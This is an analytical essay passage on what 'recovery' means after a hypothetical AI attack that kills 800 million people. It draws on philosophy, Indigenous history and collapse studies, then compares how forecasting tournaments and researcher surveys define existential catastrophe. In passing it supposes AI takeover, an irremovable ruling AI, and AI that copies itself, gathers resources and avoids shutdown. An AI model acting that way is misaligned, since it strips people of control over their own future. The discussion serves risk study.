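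Ordinary usage also supports calling the world of year 80 recovered. Historians say that Europe recovered from the Black Death, although the plague killed at least a third of its population. If recovery required the return of everything lost, no society could recover from even one death, and the word would be useless.

Some people go further and assume that humanity would recover from anything short of extinction. In a post for GiveWell (2015), Nick Beckstead describes their view that such disasters would leave long-term prospects relatively unchanged, but he disagrees because he fears for social progress. In the version published by the funder Coefficient Giving, he judges that disasters killing a substantial fraction of humanity threaten its long-run potential about as much as direct extinction risks do, or more.

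Neither Parfit's comparison nor Bostrom's classification shows that survivors have recovered. Parfit says that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace. For Bostrom, a disaster can be endurable even if people only learn to live with the damage, and he warns that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor.

### Does this ranking belittle genocide?

*Endgame Philosophy* objects that under Bostrom's definition a genocide cannot be an existential catastrophe, because it destroys one people and not all of humanity. The chapter calls this dangerously close to rationalizing the suffering of oppressed peoples for the sake of a consistent definition. It also criticizes a 2013 graph of world population on which, Bostrom observed, the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

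Defenders of Bostrom's classification can reply that it does not measure how wrong an act is. A murder is a worse act than most accidents that kill more people. Bostrom also puts genocide in the same "terminal" column as extinction, and says that a disaster humanity can endure may be terminal for persecuted groups. The chapter overstates its case when it says only an event with nobody left to measure it would qualify as existential, because one of Bostrom's four categories, "crunches", covers disasters in which human life continues but humanity's potential is permanently thwarted.

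This reply defends the classification better than it defends the graph. A population curve hardly changes if one people is wiped out while another grows, so it cannot show whether the loss mattered. Research priorities may be distorted too. The chapter's writers searched the research database Scopus in March 2020 and found 7,166 papers on genocide and 100 on "human extinction". They argue that specialists in existential risk have paid remarkably little attention to the genocide research, which presumably includes much that would help people rebuild after mass killing.

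The chapter also argues that genocide threatens the whole species, because its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human permanently. It draws on Hannah Arendt, who described concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. That aim is a good reason to fear a society that has committed genocide, but the perpetrators may not achieve it, and the destruction of one people need not leave humanity with only a fraction of its potential. If part of humanity's value lies in its variety, however, every people that disappears makes even the best possible future slightly worse, and calling a genocide "not existential" without saying more leaves out that loss.

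### Can later lives make up for the dead?

On some moral views, how good an outcome is depends on the claims of particular people. On such a view, the 800 million people who died had a claim not to be killed, but nobody has a claim to be born. The 800 million births that restore the population therefore do not satisfy any of the claims of those who died.

One reply is that people who don't yet exist also matter, as McMahan (1986) argues in writing about nuclear deterrence. Parfit makes the same point in *The Further Future* (1983). If he leaves a man-trap on his land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later, he is to blame, even though the child did not exist when he left it.

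These arguments show that it is wrong to ignore harm to future people, but not that creating happy people makes up for killing others. Someone could agree with Parfit that extinction is much worse than a war that kills 99% of people and still insist that nothing the survivors achieve will make up for the deaths.

Views based only on individual claims have a problem of their own by year 80. In Parfit's "Risky Policy" example, an energy policy raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The choice of policy affects who meets and has children, so the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. The attack would also change who is born. Nearly everyone alive in year 80 would have been born after it, and most would not have existed without it. A young woman who cannot speak her great-grandmother's language may feel the loss,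 but she is not worse off than she would otherwise have been.

If we compared lives only in this way, we would have to conclude that the attack had harmed almost nobody still living. Parfit thought there must be another objection to choices like the Risky Policy, but admitted he had not found the principle behind it. He also wanted people's reasons for acting to become "more impersonal". Adams (1989) questions this in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* We can include the young woman's loss in an impersonal total, but we can also end up treating one life as a replacement for another. Neither approach accounts well for both the dead and the people who inherit the damage.

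A community might have a claim that outlasts all its members. If a nation lost its land in year 1, its members in year 80 could still ask for it back, even if none of them had been born when it was taken. This would explain why some losses still need a remedy after all the original victims have died, but only if the community survives.

### Surviving the end of a way of life

A people can survive in large numbers and still lose what made sense of their lives. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear (2006) bases his account of such a loss on a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation. Plenty Coups said that his people lost heart after the buffalo disappeared, and that "after this nothing happened."

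Hunting and war were central to Crow life. Near the end of the nineteenth century, the Crow came under pressure to give up hunting and live on a reservation. When Frank Linderman interviewed Plenty Coups in 1927, the chief spoke freely about his life before the mid-1880s but had nothing to say about the years since, according to The Christian Century's review of Lear's *Radical Hope*. In his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor writes that many Crow people survive but their culture is gone.

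This loss can extend to the meaning of an act, not just the ability to perform it. A Crow warrior could "count coups" by performing certain acts of bravery, such as planting a coup-stick in battle. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus distinguishes a way of life that has become impossible from one that has become unintelligible, and thinks Lear wavers between the two. If a government forbids war parties, planting a coup-stick becomes impossible. If Crow warfare disappears as a way of life, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but it would no longer count as planting a coup-stick.

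Removing an obstacle may be enough to restore a way of life that was only blocked, but not one that has lost what it depended on. In year 40, the ban kept a programmer from doing her old job, but she still understood it and could go back to it if the ban ended. People whose customs depended on a vanished herd or an abandoned valley might have nothing to go back to.

Lear leaves open the possibility that such a people can recover. He calls Plenty Coups's hope radical because the chief refused to despair even though he could no longer say what he was hoping for. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear describes an exhibition that Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, organized about a century later at the Field Museum in Chicago. It followed a year of argument over how to design it and who would do what. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her that she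 had counted coups that day.

Lear says that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this meaning. The Crow had extended the idea themselves, rather than restoring the old practice or swapping it for something unrelated. The story is encouraging evidence that meaning can return in a new form, but it is one event, told by a friend of the Crow whose institute had helped bring it about. Lear does not claim to know what Plenty Coups meant. Some Crow elders had earlier asked Lear how the Jewish people had survived, because they did not know whether their own tribe would still exist in 50 years.

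In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe*, Whyte (2019) questions the idea that catastrophe lies in the future, pointing out that Indigenous peoples in North America have already lived through at least one ecological catastrophe caused by others. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains, where they had to adapt quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. Whyte argues that some of their descendants already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia.

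Whyte describes present conditions as well as memories. He writes that his people have worse health and less wealth than others in the Great Lakes region, and less power to protect their environment or get real political representation. For them, a return to the world of 2026 would restore the conditions left by an earlier defeat. An observer who used that world as the baseline could truthfully say that humanity had recovered, even though some peoples had not yet recovered from much older harm.

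Almost every society has suffered some past disaster, so an observer judging recovery has to choose a starting date. A claim of recovery should therefore state which catastrophe people have recovered from. It should also account for groups that were already badly off at the starting date, since the world can recover from one catastrophe while some groups have not recovered from an earlier one.

Whyte also gives a reason not to define recovery as a return to a fixed past. Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, traditionally changed their political institutions with the seasons to suit the ecosystems around them. Part of what colonial rule took from them was the power to keep changing in their own way. He suggests asking how both ancestors and descendants would judge the present, which would let a people change without treating every change as a loss. The answers would still be speculative,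 since neither group can be consulted.

### Should people want the old order back?

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many ordinary people lived better after the collapse of "Goliaths", his name for large societies built on hierarchies. If he is right, judging recovery by the return of old states and cities may mean counting the return of these people's oppressors as recovery.

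Much of Kemp's evidence in *The rewards of ruin*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, comes from skeletons, since taller people have usually had better food and less disease. He writes that kings in Mycenaean Greece were about 6 centimetres taller than peasants, and that men across the eastern Mediterranean grew taller after the late Bronze Age empires fell. Romans were 8 centimetres shorter than they might have been if heights in Italy had kept rising at the earlier rate. After the Western Roman Empire fell, people across continental Europe became taller and had healthier teeth. Kemp suggests that people who no longer paid tax in grain had more to eat and a more varied diet.

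Kemp's modern example is Somalia, where the government collapsed in 1991. He reports that conflict increased but almost every measure of the quality of life improved, and by significantly more than in stable neighbouring countries.

Kemp also warns that accounts of collapse come mostly from people who served rulers. The *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, Egyptian poems about the fall of the Old Kingdom, contain more complaints about the rise of the poor than about civil war. They were written by a later pharaoh's scribes, who had good reason to make life without a pharaoh look terrible. The council in the hypothetical case would have the same reason to exaggerate the chaos it had ended. According to a review of Kemp's book in The Tyee (2025), there is always someone after a collapse who wants to restore the old empire to greatness.

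The main weakness of this evidence is that it leaves out the people the collapse killed. Kemp acknowledges a "survivor effect" in some cases. After the Black Death, workers were scarce and could demand higher wages, and average height rose. The average life can therefore improve after a disaster partly because the disaster killed so many people.

Parfit shows that judging the world only by its worst-off group can be badly misleading. In a variant of his case "Only France Survives", every other nation disappears and the French become much worse off, but they still live better than the poorest nation did before. By this measure the world has improved, which Parfit calls absurd.

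Kemp answers that old death tolls are unreliable, because a population may have fallen as people moved away. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, but many left after the free grain stopped. The Syrian civil war displaced about 20 times as many people as it killed. This is a fair defence of his view of Rome, but it doesn't apply to a disaster known to have killed 800 million people.

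Height is also an imperfect measure of welfare. People may have grown taller because there was less disease outside crowded cities, even if they had fewer goods. Wealthy Romans often cremated their dead, so the surviving skeletons may include too few of the best fed. In *The people's history of collapse*, Florian Jehn (2025) is sympathetic to Kemp but thinks Rome's fall was bad for much of its population, because many regions had come to depend on trade between specialized producers. Modern cities depend on trade far more, so survivors probably wouldn't benefit if power, medicine and food supplies failed.

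Kemp's argument is more convincing about what people should rebuild. An observer who counts the fall of an oppressive government in year 1 as a scar, even if its former subjects govern themselves by year 80, is taking the rulers' side.

### Three verdicts and three ways of scoring

A disaster is not an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's long-term prospects survive it. People have recovered when they have regained what they lost, up to some stated standard. They are compensated when they receive something else that is worth as much to them. If a machine crushes a woman's hand and her employer pays her enough money, she has been compensated for an injury that was never an existential catastrophe, but she has not recovered the hand.

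Compensation has to reach the people who suffered the loss. A rich society in year 200 might gain much more than the attack destroyed, but those gains would go to other people. Even year 80 would be too late for most survivors, since anyone who was 20 when the attack happened would be 100. A catastrophe that makes people more careful can improve humanity's prospects, as the example of later attempts showed, without compensating any of its victims.

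The simplest way to score the world of year 80 is a yes-or-no threshold. For example, the world might count as recovered if output, population and long-term prospects had each reached 95% of their baseline. This gives a clear answer, but it leaves out everything it doesn't measure. This world and one in which the AI had killed eight people would both count as recovered. Adding the dead as another measure wouldn't work, because then no world with any deaths could pass.

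Scoring recovery by degree would distinguish a world that is 60% recovered from one that is 95% recovered. But a single percentage hides the weight given to each kind of loss. Suppose output counts for half of the score and surviving languages for a twentieth. A 10% rise in output would then offset the extinction of every language on Earth. Few people would accept that trade if asked directly, but they might accept an index that implied it. A single percentage also hides who bears the losses, since large gains in one region can offset the ruin of another.

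Separate scores keep gains in one area from offsetting losses in another. A report on year 80 might put output at 98% of trend, population at 105% of its old level and surviving languages at 97% of the old number, and list the dead without a percentage. Readers could then see that economic recovery had not undone the deaths. However, they would have to decide for themselves how much each loss matters, and a government could publicize only its best figure.

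Separate scores can also hide the connections between losses. LaDuke argues that peoples and species are lost together, which is easy to miss if one office counts languages and another counts forests. The scores would also miss the loss of a people nobody had recorded. And some forms of recovery can't be listed in advance, because nobody in 1927 could have known that a museum exhibition would one day count as a coup.

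## What do forecasts and surveys count as a failure to recover?

Many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, but few have estimated how likely survivors would be to recover. Forecasters usually settle that question when they define the outcome, often without discussing it. Under most published definitions, the hypothetical case would not count as a failure at year 40, even though 800 million people have died and an emergency council still rules.

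### A million years below a trillion dollars

The most precise definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that FRI ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were "skeptics", including nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were "concerned" and included AI safety researchers. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

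FRI defined this as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse was unrecoverable if it began before 2100 and one of two conditions then lasted for at least a million years without a break:

- world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- a world population below 1 million

By the end, the median skeptic put the chance at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%.

These thresholds are very low. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, and survivors who regained about 1% of it would not count as having failed to recover. A billion farmers who each produced $1,100 worth of goods a year could reach that level without ever regaining industry. A slow recovery would not count as a failure either. Rodriguez's pessimistic range for a new industrial revolution went up to 33,000 years, only about 3% of the time FRI required.

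The definition covers two of Ord's three types of existential catastrophe, extinction and collapse, but omits dystopia. A rich world under a permanent dictator or an AI that nobody could remove would not count. The omission affected at least one forecast. A concerned participant lowered theirs after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", although they may have been just as worried about losing control as before.

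Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. Dividing each group's final median for existential catastrophe by these figures suggests that the concerned group expected about 60% of such disasters to end in extinction or permanent collapse, and the skeptics about 12%. These estimates are rough, because each group's two medians may come from different people and an existential catastrophe could take longer than five years. But they suggest that the groups disagreed about what would happen to the survivors as well as about how likely such a disaster was.

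Some skeptics took seriously an outcome close to the hypothetical case, in which humanity recovers from a major collapse "and then either controls or does not develop AI". That future does not count as a catastrophe on FRI's main question.

### Catastrophe and extinction

In its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. It counted the deaths of 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, and fewer than 5,000 people left alive as extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

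On these figures, extinction makes up about a quarter of the experts' catastrophe risk and just under a fifth of the superforecasters', so both groups expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. Whether an event counts as a catastrophe or as extinction doesn't depend on what those survivors do next.

The hypothetical attack would miss the 10% threshold by 30 million deaths. If 8.3 billion people were alive beforehand, 800 million deaths would be 9.6% of them. Someone would also have to decide whether AI caused the deaths that resulted from the shutdown, since governments ordered the shutdown.

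### "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question in the 2023 survey, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean answer was 16.2%.

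AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The median doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in Hungarian. Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

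Unlike FRI's definition, this wording includes a loss of control that people survive. But nobody can tell from the answers how the 10% divides between extinction and disempowerment. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone could give the same figure as one who expects it to rule forever over people who live comfortably.

Respondents can read the word "similarly" in different ways. If an AI still ruled in year 40 but people lived well, some respondents would call that severe disempowerment and others would not. The human council is harder to classify under this wording, because it has taken power from nearly everyone but the species as a whole has not lost power to anything else.

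Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of its questions are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some ask respondents to assume that machines could outperform humans at every task. The extinction question doesn't include that assumption, though the surrounding questions could still have influenced the answers to it.

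More recent studies have reused the question. Before a public event at Harvard, the median answer to a slightly altered version was in the 40–60% range. The researchers attribute the difference from the 2023 survey partly to a self-selected audience and partly to changes in the wording and format. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 language models. Their answers probably echo published polls of researchers, so they add little independent evidence.

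### One person's three probabilities

In a 2023 post called "My views on 'doom'", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for outcomes that AI Impacts had combined. According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, he estimated:

- a 22% chance of an AI takeover
- a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete
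- a 46% chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within those ten years

Any of the three figures could be called his "probability of doom", but they cover different outcomes. He put the chance of takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that causes mass death at 11%, so he expected most people to survive about half of all takeovers. Another 9 percentage points, for causes such as a more destructive war, bring the chance of mass death to 20%. The 46% is the sum of the 22 points for takeover, those 9 points, and another 15 for ruining the future in some other way.

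This sum does not allow for recovery. Christiano first describes the 9 points as a chance that most humans die, then adds them to the total as "extinction". But if most people died in a war, the survivors might rebuild. If they fully recovered in half of these cases, the total would fall from 46% to 41.5%. The sum also counts every takeover as irreversible, even one in which the AI later returns power.

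A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* questions what "irreversibly" should cover, imagining a tyrant who rules for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance at a good future. This would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but the commenter would not call it irreversible. By that standard, the council in year 40 has irreversibly damaged the future only if its rule, or the harm it does, is permanent.

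In September 2026 Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. This warning is closest to his earlier category of takeover. Because it concerns loss of control, it cannot be read as an update to his 20% estimate for mass death.

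### Newer studies that separate outcomes

Some recent studies include political damage in their definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. In the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. The hypothetical attack would count as a catastrophe, with 800 times the threshold number of deaths, but so would a disaster that cost $101 billion and that the world recovered from within a year.

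In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Observers could check this forecast in 2040, but they still wouldn't know whether the new regimes could last for centuries.

The public also distinguishes between losing control and dying out. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control it. So at least one in ten thought a loss of control was likely but did not think the destruction of humanity was.

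The table applies these wordings to the hypothetical case and to the variation in which an AI still rules but people live well.

| Outcome | Council rules in year 40 | AI rules in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a million years of collapse (FRI, 2023) | No | No |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years (FRI tournament) | Borderline | Borderline |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment (AI Impacts) | Probably not | Depends on whether it is permanent and "severe" |
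| AI takeover (Christiano) | No | Yes |
| Most humans die (Christiano) | No | No |
| Future irreversibly messed up (Christiano) | Only if the damage lasts | Yes, since he counts every takeover |
| More than a million deaths (expert survey of 24 risks) | Yes | Yes |

None of these outcomes directly covers a decline in values. In a supplementary survey, Rosenberg and colleagues did ask about futures in which people's average rating of their own lives fell below 4 out of 10. That rating could detect widespread misery, but not a society that had become cruel to outsiders while its own members were content.

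### Forecasts that nobody can check

If world output fell below $1 trillion in 2090, nobody could confirm that FRI's condition for an unrecoverable collapse had been met until the year 1,002,090, and only if somebody had kept economic records throughout. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast. A recovery would be much easier to confirm, because a single year above $1 trillion would show that the collapse did not qualify on output.

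Definitions that use "permanent" or "irreversible" have the same problem, even though they include no number of years. After 40 years, observers can say that the council has not fallen, but not that it never will. They could estimate how likely it is to last from its control of the army or its plans for succession, but that estimate would be another forecast rather than an observed result.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. A firm prediction that everyone will die within ten years meets that test, because it would be proved wrong if anyone were alive after ten years. A forecast that gives the same event a 10% chance would not be proved wrong if the event didn't happen. Forecasters normally show that their probabilities are reliable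 by making many forecasts and comparing them with what happened, but nobody can do that with the end of civilization.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill concerns geopolitical events no more than two years away. They therefore looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. The best question was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. It would also be better evidence about the danger of an attack than about whether survivors could rebuild.

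### Why the figures can't be ranked

A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* who collects such estimates compares them, but warns that most are not directly comparable. Different time limits alone can reverse how two estimates rank. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three personal estimates of extinction risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

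Spread evenly over a century, Irving's 50% would imply about a 7% risk in the first decade, less than Hubinger's figure. Globaia's *How It Could Go* converts the tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100 into annual risks of about 1 in 2,500 for the experts and 1 in 20,000 for the superforecasters. It cannot do the same for the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, because the survey question sets no date.

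A forecast can depend as much on which outcomes it covers as on its end date. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, a 50% fall in population and very low wellbeing. The concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, whereas the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 had differed by a factor of more than 150. The gap was smaller partly because the period was longer and partly because the question included disasters that survivors might recover from.
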